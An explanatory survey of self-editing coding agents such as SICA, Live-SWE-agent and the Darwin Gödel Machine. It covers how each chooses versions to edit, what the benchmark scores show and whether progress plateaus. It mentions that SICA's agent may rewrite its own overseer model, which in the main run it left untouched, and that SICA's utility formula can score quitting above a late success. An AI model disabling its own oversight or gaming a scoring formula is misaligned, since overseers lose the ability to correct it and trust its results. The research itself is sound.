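# Single-lineage self-editing coding agents (SICA, Live-SWE-agent) and whether they plateau before archive-based systems

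## What is a self-editing coding agent, and what is a single lineage?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a code repository, run commands, change files and test the result. A self-editing coding agent does the same work on its own source code. Several research groups have built such agents since 2025, and the agents differ mainly in how they choose which version to change next. Some carry one version forward at a time, forming a single lineage. Others keep every working version in an archive and may go back to any of them. The open question is whether single-lineage agents stop improving earlier, or at a lower level, than archive-based ones.

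The idea is much older than the agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 about machines that design more capable successors, and to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, who in 1987 described learning systems that generate and evaluate modified descendants of themselves. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) judged such proofs impossible in practice and used tests instead. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), changes its own code, runs the new version on coding problems and records the score.

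### A frozen model inside an editable scaffold

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, consists of the prompts, the tools the model may call, the memory, and the control logic that determines what happens in which order. Developers can improve an agent by changing either part. In their survey, Ren and colleagues describe retraining the model as slower and more stable, and editing the scaffold as faster and easier to undo.

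Self-editing coding agents try to improve by editing their scaffold, the code around the model. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. The model is frozen, so after t rounds of editing the agent is (θ, Σₜ), and any difference in ability between two versions comes from the scaffold's code.

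The DGM's file editor shows how much an agent's code can matter. The DGM starts with two tools, a shell for running commands and a file editor. The editor can only print a whole file, create a new one, or replace a file's entire contents with text the model supplies. To correct one line of a 1,000-line file with that editor, the model has to write out all 1,000 lines again, which takes time and money and risks introducing errors into the other 999. During its run, the DGM made changes to the editor that let the model view only a chosen range of lines and replace a chosen string without rewriting the rest of the file. The model's weights stayed the same, but it had far less to read and write for each repair.

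Other systems start with the same handicap. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, which could at first only overwrite files but soon wrote itself editors based on diffs and line ranges. ELITE, built by Ren and colleagues, also begins with whole-file editing, and its viewer cuts a file off after 10,000 characters. Weak starting tools are partly a choice. Zhang and colleagues, for example, kept their first agent simple so that improvement would show clearly. Some of the early gains in these systems' scores therefore come from agents building tools that a human engineer would have supplied at the start.

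### Why an agent can edit itself, and why gains might compound

The scaffold is an ordinary code repository, and coding agents are built to edit repositories. The DGM even receives its self-improvement tasks as GitHub issues. These are the bug reports and feature requests that developers file on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the agent already learns to resolve them.

Rewriting code is not enough to make a system self-improving. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to the software an agent is working on from changes to the agent itself. A program that searches for a faster algorithm, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, makes the first kind of change. The paper counts a change as the second kind only if it comes from the agent's coding experience, the agent keeps and reuses it, and the agent's later work improves as a result.

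The designers hope the agent will not only gain tools but also get better at improving itself. If version 5 writes code better than version 4, it should also do a better job of producing version 6. Robeyns and colleagues give this as a motivation for SICA, describing the gains as "hopefully compounding". An earlier system, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), could not have had this effect because one fixed agent made all the edits to a separate agent. In SICA and the DGM, the agent that solves the tasks also does the editing.

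The hope rests on an assumption, stated by Zhang and colleagues, that a higher score on coding benchmarks means better coding and that better coding means better self-modification. The second part is less certain. Improving a scaffold takes the skill to write a change correctly and the judgement to pick a change worth making. A better file editor helps with the writing but does little for the judgement. Robeyns and colleagues reported that a key difficulty was getting the model to come up with novel and feasible ideas. In the DGM, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of failed attempts and proposes the next change, so improvements to the agent do not directly improve that decision. Under these conditions, the agent can keep improving without its rate of improvement ever rising.

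### Four rules for choosing the version to edit

A₀ is the starting agent, and A₁, A₂ and so on are its successors. Editing one version, the parent, produces a new version, the child. Every system needs a rule for picking the next parent, and four are in use.

| Rule | Next parent | Do task scores decide? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-only | The newest version that still works | No | ELITE; a DGM control run without an archive |
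| Best-so-far | The highest-scoring version to date | Yes | SICA; a DGM control run called DGM Greedy |
| Archive sampling | Any stored version, drawn at random with better odds for strong ones | Yes | DGM; Huxley-Gödel Machine |
| Runtime editing | The starting agent, afresh for each task | No | Live-SWE-agent |

Suppose A₀ to A₃ score 20%, 32%, 26% and 30%. The latest-only rule selects A₃ for the next edit, the best-so-far rule selects A₁, and archive sampling may select any of the four. Runtime editing produces no such sequence because every task starts again from A₀.

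Latest-only is the rule that takes the least compute, but a bad edit becomes the foundation for the next one. ELITE tries several edits of the same parent and combines them into one child. It automatically checks that the child's code compiles, its tools respond and its main program runs, and it keeps the current parent if the child fails. These checks cannot detect a child that runs but solves fewer tasks than its parent. When Ren and colleagues scored the versions from one run after it had finished, they found two such drops in a sequence of five accepted updates.

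The best-so-far rule never builds on a version that scored worse, so it can get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose a new search tool confuses the model unless the prompt is also rewritten. Adding the tool alone lowers the score, so the rule abandons that version before the prompt change can be tried. Archive sampling is meant to avoid this. In the DGM, a version's odds of selection rise with its score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but they never reach zero, so a version with a poor score can still be a stepping stone. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) uses Thompson sampling: it draws a random but plausible success rate for each version from its record of solved and failed tasks, and the version with the highest draw becomes the parent. Both methods use some of their testing budget on the children of weak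 parents.

SICA, by Robeyns and colleagues, keeps an archive in the sense that it stores every past version with its benchmark results. The agent has a tool that summarises this record and is instructed to look through it for an improvement to make. But SICA does not choose among parents. The best version so far, on a measure that counts running time and cost as well as correct answers, always edits its own code. The agent can therefore learn from an abandoned version, but that version's code is not carried forward unless the agent writes it again.

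SICA's family tree can branch. If A₂ and A₃ both score below A₁, then A₂, A₃ and A₄ are all children of A₁. It is still a single lineage in the sense used here, because only one version can become a parent at any moment.

The fourth rule belongs to Live-SWE-agent (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which extends itself while solving a single issue. SICA, ELITE and the DGM instead edit offline, between tasks, and use the improved agent afterwards. Live-SWE-agent starts from mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands, and writes small scripts as it needs them. One script edited files and gave a warning when the text to be replaced was missing; another displayed library catalogue records in readable form. The main loop does not change. Xia and colleagues initialise the agent with its basic tools for each issue, which implies that the scripts are discarded when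 the issue is closed. Zhou and colleagues still include the system in their survey because it reuses its new tools within the task.

Live-SWE-agent therefore has no sequence of versions whose scores could rise and then plateau. It gets one score for each model and benchmark, so we can compare it with the final score of an offline run but not with how that run's scores changed across versions.

### What the benchmarks measure

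Most of the scores come from three collections of programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks built from real GitHub issues in Python projects, and human developers checked that each description gives enough information to solve the problem. The agent receives the issue and the repository and has to change the code. A task counts as resolved if the tests for the issue pass afterwards and the existing tests that should still pass do so. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. (Zhang and colleagues write "SWE-bench" for short when they mean the Verified set.)

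SWE-bench Pro works in much the same way but is harder. Its 731 public tasks cover several programming languages and are meant to match the complexity of commercial software. Polyglot consists of 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from the practice site Exercism. Most require writing a solution from scratch in one file, so they test searching and cross-file editing less than SWE-bench does. The public Polyglot leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again, but Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt, so their figures are lower than they would be under the leaderboard's rules. They also note that the SWE-bench tasks were probably in the models' training data, which is less likely for Polyglot.

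Hardly anyone runs these benchmarks in full during a self-editing run because it costs too much. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they used in 2025. At that rate, all 500 tasks would cost roughly $2,900, and running them on each of the 80 versions in one DGM run would cost over $230,000. They tested in stages instead. Each new version first ran on 10 tasks to check that it could still edit code. Those that passed ran on 50 more, and only the leading ones ran on another 140. One run still took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

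Other groups also tested on subsets of benchmarks, but with different tasks. Robeyns and colleagues drew 50 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified. The DGM's first 60 tasks all come from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx. Ren and colleagues ran their comparison on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then tested the finished agents on 50 Verified tasks and 50 Polyglot tasks taken from the DGM work. Scores on these subsets are therefore not directly comparable.

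### How far to trust a score from 50 tasks

A resolve rate from a subset is an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll, and its precision depends on the number of tasks. If an agent resolves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 50 tasks and a rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 14 points, so an agent that resolves 25 of 50 tasks might have a true rate anywhere between 36% and 64%. On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the margin shrinks to about 4 points.

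The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger set, with one attempt at each. When two agents attempt the same 50 tasks, a comparison between them is usually more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because both face the same sample. The model's own randomness remains, since the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another.

### Two meanings of "reaches a ceiling sooner"

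A lineage has reached a ceiling when further edits raise its score by no more than measurement noise. Ceilings are hard to identify on small subsets of tasks. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, so a lineage whose true score rises by a point or two per version can look flat for several versions in a row.

People who claim that a single lineage reaches its ceiling sooner may mean that it levels off after fewer versions or less spending, or that it levels off at a lower score. The first can happen without the second. If a single lineage levels off at 50% after 8 versions and an archive levels off at 50% after 60, the lineage stops improving much sooner but is the better method, because it reaches the same score with fewer versions. If the lineage levels off at 40% instead, that is a real defect, though a team that can pay for only 8 versions might still prefer it.

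The answer can also depend on how effort is measured. SICA's main run had 15 rounds and cost about $7,000, while the DGM's run made 80 versions for about $22,000, so SICA's run cost less in total but more per version. The end of a run doesn't necessarily mark a ceiling. Robeyns and colleagues stopped after 15 rounds and wrote that they had not reached the point of saturating their benchmarks.

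## How does SICA rewrite its own code, and how did its scores move over fifteen rounds?

SICA works in rounds, and each round adds one version of the agent to the record. Robeyns and colleagues, who presented the system as a talk at an ICLR 2025 workshop on self-improving models, describe a loop of four steps:

1. The newest version attempts every benchmark task, and the loop stores its scores, costs and running times in the archive.
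2. The loop compares all the versions so far and picks the best one.
3. The best version starts up with instructions to study the archive, find one improvement to its own code and implement it.
4. The edited code becomes the next version, and the loop returns to step 1.

The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds and returns the last version it made, even if an earlier one was better.

### What one edit looks like

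Robeyns and colleagues include the log of a typical self-edit, which took about ten minutes and cost roughly $6 in model calls. The main agent first called a helper, the archive explorer, which compared past versions of the agent, looked at the tasks on which it had done best and worst, and read its documentation. The explorer consulted a reasoning model twice and then recommended one feature, a component named DiffSummarizer.

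The main agent handed that recommendation to a software-developer helper, which read the related files, wrote the component and some tests, fixed the bugs that the tests exposed, and logged the change. It made its corrections with a diff-based editing tool that an earlier self-edit had added, which saved work. A second helper then tried to test the component by launching the whole agent with it. That command failed after 120 seconds, so the helper tested the component alone, and it passed.

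The check showed only that the DiffSummarizer component ran. To find out whether it helps the agent solve more tasks, SICA has to run the benchmarks again, which costs more than the edit did. Each poor idea therefore incurs the cost of both an edit and a full test before SICA can drop that version.

### The agent it starts from

Robeyns and colleagues call their starting agent "sophisticated", while the project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, describes it as a minimal agent that "can just about perform the meta-improvement task". Both descriptions fit because the agent's organisation is elaborate but its tools are poor.

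The main agent can look at files and directories, but it has no tools for doing the work itself and is prompted to delegate. It has three sub-agents, one each for coding, general problem solving and hard reasoning. Each takes a text request and returns a text answer. Delegating saves space in the main agent's context, which is the text a model reads before producing its next output. A sub-agent may read dozens of files, but the main agent receives only a summary.

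The agent has tools to open and close files, overwrite a file, run a shell command, do arithmetic, submit an answer and summarise the archive. A few other tools pass results between agents. The agent has no efficient way to change part of a file and no tool to analyse the structure of code.

An overseer, which is another language model running in a parallel thread, monitors this work by reading a log of every message, tool call and sub-agent call. At each check, it sets the time of the next one. If an agent is going in circles or has drifted from its task, the overseer can put a message into that agent's context or, after at least one warning, cancel it. Under a rule in the overseer's prompt, an agent that is changing its own code must not test a new tool by calling it directly, because the running program still contains the old code. The agent must instead launch the edited version as a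 separate process or write a test script.

The agent may rewrite any of this, including the overseer. In the main run it left the overseer alone.

### How ADAS differs

SICA's loop follows Meta Agent Search, which Hu, Lu and Clune described in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). A "meta" agent running on GPT-4 writes other agents, which run on the cheaper GPT-3.5 and answer questions in reading, mathematics and science. The meta agent reads an archive of its earlier designs, describes a new idea and implements it, reviewing the design twice to check that it is new. It then gets up to five attempts to fix errors. The loop scores the new agent, adds it to the archive and starts again, for 25 or 30 rounds.

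The designs improved a good deal. The best of them scored 53.4% on a multilingual mathematics test, against 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent, and 79.4 against 65.8 on reading comprehension. The gain on harder science questions was small, 34.6% against 31.6%, and the margins of error overlapped. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those questions, regardless of the agent's code.

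But the meta agent never changed, and Hu and colleagues left improving it to future work. SICA takes that step by using the best version in its archive as the meta agent.

SICA also edits far more code than ADAS. The ADAS meta agent writes one function, "forward", which takes in a question and returns an answer, inside a framework of under 100 lines. SICA may change any file of a working coding agent. ADAS has an advantage as an experiment because Hu and colleagues searched on one set of questions and reported results on another, whereas Robeyns and colleagues report scores on the same tasks whose results the agent could study between rounds.

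### What "best" means in SICA

SICA ranks versions by a utility that combines correctness, money and time. For a score s between 0 and 1, a cost of c dollars and a running time of t seconds,

U = 0.5 s + 0.25 (1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25 (1 − min(1, t/300))

Any cost of $10 or more counts as $10. After 300 seconds the loop cancels the attempt and halves U.

An agent that scores 0.5, spends $2 and takes 120 seconds gets 0.25 for its score, 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for cost and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for time, a total of 0.60. The timeout penalty would halve that to 0.30. An attempt with the same score and cost that reaches the 300-second limit gets nothing for time, so its total is 0.45 before the penalty and 0.225 after.

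On a hard task, the formula can score quitting above a late success. An agent that gives up immediately, at almost no cost, earns 0.25 for low cost and 0.25 for speed, for a total of 0.50. An agent that solves the task completely for $2 but is still running at the time limit earns (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35. SICA shows no sign of drifting toward quitting, since its scores rose while its average time per task fell by only 16 seconds, from 130 to 114.

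Selection follows the SWE-bench score only loosely, because it is one of four scores that make up s. If the four count equally, SWE-bench accounts for an eighth of the utility, and a gain of 9 points on it adds about 0.011. An extra 45 cents or 14 seconds per task cancels that gain.

### The tests and the models

The main run used four tests, including a fixed sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 50 random problems from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench problems resemble competitive programming and need more reasoning than file handling.

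Robeyns and colleagues made the other two tests from public code repositories. For the file-editing test, they looked for substantial changes between consecutive commits. The agent receives the earlier version of a file and must turn it into the later one, and its score depends on how close it gets. For the symbol test, the agent sees one place where a Python project uses a function, class or variable and must report the file, line and column where the project defines it.

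SICA ran almost entirely on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (October 2024), with OpenAI's o3-mini for its reasoning sub-agent. Models have improved a lot since then, so the absolute scores are out of date. The change in scores from round to round is still informative, because the models stayed fixed while the agent's code changed.

### Fifteen rounds of scores

The table pairs each version's SWE-bench score with the edit that Robeyns and colleagues list under the same number. They name fourteen edits for fifteen rounds. Cost and time are per-task averages over all four tests.

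| Round | Edit that produced the version | SWE-bench score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting agent | 17% | $1.91 | 130 s |
| 1 | Editor that picks a method for each change | 14% | $1.71 | 124 s |
| 2 | Quicker tool for overwriting files | 17% | $2.45 | 151 s |
| 3 | Diff-based methods added to the editor | 22% | $1.84 | 127 s |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the diff checker | 38% | $2.70 | 148 s |
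| 5 | Tool that summarises relevant code | 30% | $2.17 | 135 s |
| 6 | Clean-up of the editor's input | 37% | $2.21 | 134 s |
| 7 | File tracking to verify edits | 33% | $2.15 | 135 s |
| 8 | Shorter diff output | 27% | $2.03 | 129 s |
| 9 | Symbol locator based on syntax trees | 47% | $2.03 | 126 s |
| 10 | Special routing for file-editing tasks | 46% | $1.77 | 107 s |
| 11 | Size threshold of 100 KB for large files | 44% | $2.25 | 130 s |
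| 12 | Locator that combines text search and syntax trees | 44% | $1.58 | 104 s |
| 13 | Diffs shortened according to context | 27% | $1.66 | 113 s |
| 14 | Locator parses only the relevant code | 53% | $2.20 | 117 s |
| 15 | None named | 51% | $1.70 | 115 s |

SICA's headline rise from 17% to 53% compares the starting agent with round 14. The last version scored 51%. Counting solved tasks out of 50 can give only even percentages, so scores such as 17%, 33% and 53% must include something else. Half credit for tasks that ran out of time would produce them, but Robeyns and colleagues label the column only as accuracy.

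Single rounds jump about too much to read one at a time. Averages show three levels.

| Average over rounds | SWE-bench | File editing | Symbol location | LiveCodeBench | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 17.5% | 86% | 33% | 62% | 133 s |
| 4 to 8 | 33% | 92% | 32% | 60% | 136 s |
| 9 to 15 | 45% | 89% | 39% | 66% | 116 s |

SWE-bench accounts for most of the improvement. LiveCodeBench dipped slightly but ended about 4 points above where it started, and file editing started high and had little room to rise. Symbol location stayed flat for nine rounds and then gained about 7 points. Robeyns and colleagues attribute its low scores to poor data, since some symbols belong to external libraries that weren't installed in the test environment, so no agent could find their definitions. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, the agent improved little, and the models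 already did well without the agent.

### Which edits moved the score

The first jump in score, from 22% in round 3 to 38% in round 4, fits with improvements to the file editor. The early rounds went into finding something better than whole-file replacement, and SICA added diff-based methods in round 3. The round 4 edit only simplified some tests for one component, which should hardly help an agent fix bugs in Django. Version 3 was probably already better than its 22% suggested, with the gain showing up a round late because each score came from a sample of only 50 tasks.

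The second step came in round 9 and has a clearer cause, a new symbol locator that used an abstract syntax tree, which represents a program as nested functions, classes and statements. The locator lets the agent look up where a project defines a function, while an ordinary text search would return every line that mentions the name. The symbol score rose from 33% to 40% and the SWE-bench score from 27% to 47%. Robeyns and colleagues say that the gains carried over to other tasks, but that the locator perhaps exploited the fact that their tests were mostly in Python. The 20-point jump on SWE-bench overstates the gain, because round 8 had the lowest score of rounds 4 to 8. Measured against the average of those rounds, the gain is about 12 points.

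Round 13 shows how the best-so-far rule can keep a bad edit from being passed on. The score fell from 44% to 27% after an edit that shortened diffs according to their context, then reached its peak of 53% in the next round. Either number could be luck, depending on how noisy a 50-task score is. The results table does not name each version's parent, but we can estimate it from the utility formula. If the four tests count equally and timeouts are ignored, version 12 gets 0.670 and version 13 gets 0.632, so version 12 would have written version 14. The list of edits fits this, since edit 14 speeds up the locator that edit 12 introduced. Under the latest-only rule, version 14 would have inherited whatever was wrong with version 13.

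Version 14 scores only 0.657 by the same estimate. It solved 53% of SWE-bench tasks, against 44% for version 12, but it cost 62 cents more per task and took 13 seconds longer. If the estimate is right, the version that did best on SWE-bench never became a parent. Version 4 solved 38%, but its higher cost, longer running time and weak LiveCodeBench result leave it at 0.573, behind version 3 at 0.600.

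Applied to the whole run, the estimate gives one surviving line through versions 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, and the other eight edits are not carried forward into version 15. Some of the margins are under 0.01 and timeout penalties could reverse them, so the exact line is uncertain. It is more certain that the fifteen rounds produced a chain of far fewer than fifteen improvements, and that a version with a good SWE-bench score can be left out of that chain.

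### The five-minute limit

SICA's starting score of 17% is low for its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic, the model's developer, reported 49% for the same version on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using a short prompt and two tools, one for shell commands and one for editing files. Princeton's HAL leaderboard for the benchmark lists the model at 38%. Such gaps are common, and Epoch AI concludes that results on this benchmark depend as much on the scaffold as on the model's abilities.

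Much of SICA's handicap came from its five-minute time limit. In Anthropic's tests, the agent worked until the model decided it had finished or had filled its context, and many successful attempts took hundreds of turns. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit, and to a lesser degree the cost cap, may have pushed SICA's initial scores below what the model could do, especially on long tasks like those in SWE-bench. They also say that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost, which SWE-bench results do not usually reflect to the same degree.

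SICA's score can therefore rise either because the agent can now solve a problem it couldn't before, or because a repair that used to take six minutes now takes four. The gains from better editing probably come largely from speed, and a longer time limit would have shrunk them.

After fourteen edits, SICA peaked at 53%, about the level Anthropic's engineers had already reached with two well-made tools. One of them, an editing tool, replaces a given piece of text only if it occurs exactly once, and SICA spent much of its run working toward tools of this sort. SICA's five-minute limit on each attempt made its score harder to reach, but the agent was tested on a tenth as many tasks, could study those tasks, and had help from o3-mini. The two scores are too close, and were measured too differently, to rank.

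### Did the run level off?

Robeyns and colleagues say their "relatively short runs" did not saturate the benchmarks, though they expect future systems to run out of things to learn from a fixed set of tests. The SWE-bench scores do not suggest a plateau either, since the two highest came in the last two rounds.

It would be hard to show from the same scores that the agent was still improving. Rounds 9 to 12 all scored between 44% and 47%, and round 13 scored far lower. Without round 13, the average for rounds 9 to 15 is 47.5%. Rounds 14 and 15 beat that by 5.5 and 3.5 points, which is only two or three tasks out of 50. Another jump like those at rounds 4 and 9 would have settled the question, but the run ended at round 15, so we can't tell whether one was coming.

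### Early ideas shape later ones

Path dependency, as Robeyns and colleagues call it, is the limitation most relevant to single lineages. They found that the agent's first feature ideas often heavily influenced later ones, which became variations on the same theme. Runs that began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often went on to produce poorer suggestions, so they expect results to vary more from run to run. The README at Ecosyste.ms lists the problem as something to work on.

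The edits from the main run look like a case of this. Ten of the fourteen concern how the agent changes files or displays the changes, and the other four concern how it finds code. None gives the agent a new way to plan a repair, reproduce a bug or check a patch before submitting it, although the agent was free to change any of these.

The choice of tests could explain the same pattern. Two of the four tests measure file editing and symbol location, and half of the utility depends on cost and speed. An agent that studied its results and worked on whatever raised its score would also spend its rounds on editors and locators, even if its earlier ideas had no influence on later ones. The README describes the starting agent as able to specialise itself to the benchmark tasks it is given. One main run cannot separate the two explanations. That would require repeating the run with different tests,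 or starting it several times from different first edits.

A later experiment on ADAS-style agents did test whether reading the record of earlier designs helps. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) compared three kinds of record for a meta agent. In the cumulative condition, it saw every earlier design with its scores, as in ADAS. In the parallel condition, it saw only the seven initial designs, so it created each new design without seeing the other new ones. In the evolutionary condition, it saw the seven best designs so far. The researchers used the same four kinds of question as Hu and colleagues and averaged the results over three runs.

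| What the meta agent saw | Average test score of the best agent | Multilingual mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No search: best of the seven initial designs | 49.0 | 38.4 |
| Cumulative: every earlier design | 52.2 | 41.2 |
| Parallel: only the initial designs | 55.9 | 51.8 |
| Evolutionary: the seven best so far | 55.2 | 53.5 |

El and colleagues found that their meta agent did worse when it read its whole archive than when it read none of it, which weakens one of the arguments for keeping an archive. Hu and colleagues had traced the ideas in one of their runs and shown that its best agent combined elements from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well when they first appeared. This shows that the meta agent can reuse old ideas, but not that it needed them, because the whole run used the archive.

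Showing only the best designs removed the penalty but reduced variety. Agents from the evolutionary condition were more likely to get the same questions right than agents from the parallel condition, and the parallel agents as a group covered the most questions. The two conditions scored about the same on new questions, so building on the best designs gave no advantage there over independent attempts.

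The result carries over to SICA only in part. The agents in this study answered questions with a single function, and the meta agent never changed. Scores also varied between runs, by 7.8 points in one of the parallel results, so the gap between 55.9 and 55.2 is too small to interpret. The cumulative condition's deficit of more than 10 points in mathematics is harder to dismiss. SICA combines two things that El and colleagues tested separately, since its agent consults the full archive and always builds on the best version. If the results hold for coding agents, reading the archive may be causing SICA to miss good ideas, and its choice of parent may be narrowing the range of those that remain. Changing what the agent reads is the easier remedy because it keeps the single lineage and its testing budget unchanged.

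## How does Live-SWE-agent extend itself while solving one issue?

SICA reruns its benchmarks after every edit. Live-SWE-agent, which Xia and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released in November 2025, does not, and it discards its tools after each issue. The only way to see what the tools add is to compare its score with that of the agent it starts from.

### The agent underneath

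That agent, mini-SWE-agent, works through an issue one shell command at a time. At each step the model writes its reasoning and one command, and the program runs the command in a new shell and returns the exit code and output. Directory changes and variables are lost when each shell closes, but files stay on disk. If a command prints 10,000 characters or more, the model gets only the first and last 5,000. The agent stops when the model submits its patch, or after 250 steps or $3 of model calls.

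The team that runs the SWE-bench leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent to compare language models. On the leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified*, the team explains that it does not tune the agent for higher scores and makes only general fixes and clarifications to the prompt, to keep the comparison fair to every model. Anyone who rewrites the prompt to raise the score therefore starts with an advantage over this baseline.

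How much an agent loses by having only a shell depends on the benchmark. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, compares mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, with SWE-agent, a larger program with hand-made tools for viewing and editing files, using the same two DeepSeek V4 models for both. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, SWE-agent resolved about 58.5% and mini-SWE-agent 55.7%. On Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, SWE-agent led by 17.5 points with one model and 21 with the other. Only the Claw-SWE-Bench lead was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so better tools may add little on SWE-bench tasks.

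### Two additions to the prompt

Loading one configuration file turns mini-SWE-agent into Live-SWE-agent. Xia and colleagues changed only the text that the model reads.

The first change is a block of instructions in the opening prompt. Under these instructions, the model should write its tools in Python, make them runnable from the command line, and have them print informative output or error messages. A tool may serve any purpose and need not be useful beyond the current issue. The model should write at least a simple editor, to use instead of shell commands for changing files. The prompt then gives an example, with a skeleton script and the command that runs it.

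The second change is a reflection message that the model receives after each command's output. The model must review its steps so far and decide whether any tool would help with the current problem. It is also told not to forgo a useful tool just because it has basic shell commands. When a command's output is too long to display in full, the model is instead advised to run a narrower command or write a tool that displays fewer lines.

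Xia and colleagues argue that an agent finds out which tools it needs only by working on the problem, and that a large ready-made set can overwhelm and mislead it. They therefore object to the simpler approach of giving the agent a good set of tools at the start, as SWE-agent's designers did. Their objection also applies to SICA, which arrives at one set of tools and uses it for every task.

### One issue, step by step

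Open Library is a project that catalogues books. It reads MARC files, a format for library records, and some of these files are binary. Among the scripts that Xia and colleagues publish is one that Live-SWE-agent wrote for an issue involving these files. In the workflow that the prompt recommends, the agent would use it like this:

1. The model lists the files in the repository and looks for the code that reads MARC records. It reads the reflection message after each command, and at this stage nothing about the problem calls for a special tool.
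2. It finds that the relevant test records are binary, so printing them in the shell produces mostly unreadable characters. It writes a script, marc_analyzer.py, and saves it in the system's temporary directory.
3. The script imports Open Library's own MARC reader, opens a record and prints the book's details, including its languages or a note that there are none. The model runs it on several test records to learn what the project's code extracts from each.
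4. The model changes the source code, using an editing script that it has also written.
5. It runs the analyser again to check the patch, tries some edge cases, and submits the difference between the old code and the new. The scripts are outside the repository, so they are not part of the patch.

The analyser uses the project's own reader, so the model can see the effect of a bug in that reader before the patch and check that the effect is gone afterwards. A general file viewer could not do this, and an engineer designing tools for a coding agent would have little reason to include a MARC analyser.

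Live-SWE-agent's editing script addresses a problem with sed, the usual shell command for replacing text in a file. If the text to be replaced does not occur in the file, sed changes nothing, prints no warning and returns the code for success. A model that gets one space wrong in the old text may conclude that it has made the edit. It then runs its tests, sees the same failure, and may start looking for a second bug that does not exist. The script can replace, insert or delete text, and it prints a warning when the old text is missing from the lines the model named.

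### The other tools it writes

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent wrote an average of 3.28 tools per issue on a sample of 50 tasks. Many were variations on a few tools for editing, viewing and searching files. One search script skips hidden folders and folders of generated or installed code, prints two lines of context around each match, and stops after 20 matches. Xia and colleagues give a shell command that does nearly the same, but it needs seven options and a second program to cut off the output, and the model would have to write all of this correctly for each search.

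Live-SWE-agent wrote a more elaborate script, which analyses Go code, for an issue in Navidrome, a project in SWE-bench Pro. The script can find where a file defines a function or data structure, list every reference to a name, and list the file's imports. Live-SWE-agent solved the issue, which the best earlier agent had not. SICA's syntax-tree locator does a similar job, but the Go script searches for text patterns instead of parsing the program. Unusual formatting could make it miss matches, but it only has to work on one repository.

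To see how much the tools vary, Xia and colleagues converted each script's text into a list of numbers, so that similar scripts have similar numbers, and plotted the scripts on a map. Scripts for Open Library formed their own cluster, and the editing scripts formed a loose one. The map shows that the agent fits its tools to the project, but not whether those tools solve more issues than a good standard set would. The loose cluster of editing scripts also means that the agent writes much the same tool again for hundreds of issues.

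### Is this self-editing?

Live-SWE-agent changes less of itself than SICA does. Its prompt and main loop stay fixed, and the shell is still its only direct way to act. A new tool is a file that the shell can run. The unmodified mini-SWE-agent can also create such files, and its recommended workflow includes writing a script to reproduce the bug. Live-SWE-agent differs in having instructions and reminders to write tools.

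This can still reasonably be called self-editing. If an engineer added a file editor to an agent, we would call that a change to the scaffold, and the model has the same options at the next step whoever wrote the editor. Xia and colleagues treat tools as a first step and expect the same idea to extend to the prompt, the workflow and the rest of the agent's code. They also suggest keeping useful tools for later issues.

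The label matters little to the question of plateaus, though, because an agent that discards its tools cannot build on any edit, good or bad, over ten rounds.

*Gödel Agent* (2024), an earlier system, went further in changing itself as it ran. It can modify its own logic, including the part that does the modifying, with only high-level objectives to guide it. The experiments aimed to show that this kind of recursive self-improvement is feasible. The agent has to write all the code for its tasks itself, which the paper lists as a significant difficulty.

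*Gödel Agent* also describes how a self-editing agent could reach a ceiling. As the agent's code grows more complex, the agent may need far more intelligence to understand it, so an agent that can rewrite all of itself at the start may later lose that ability. The paper leaves open at what point this would happen. Live-SWE-agent avoids the problem because its code never grows from one issue to the next.

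### Results on the full benchmarks

Xia and colleagues ran Live-SWE-agent once on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with each of four models. It beat mini-SWE-agent with all four.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Cost per issue, mini / Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 | $0.04 / $0.05 |
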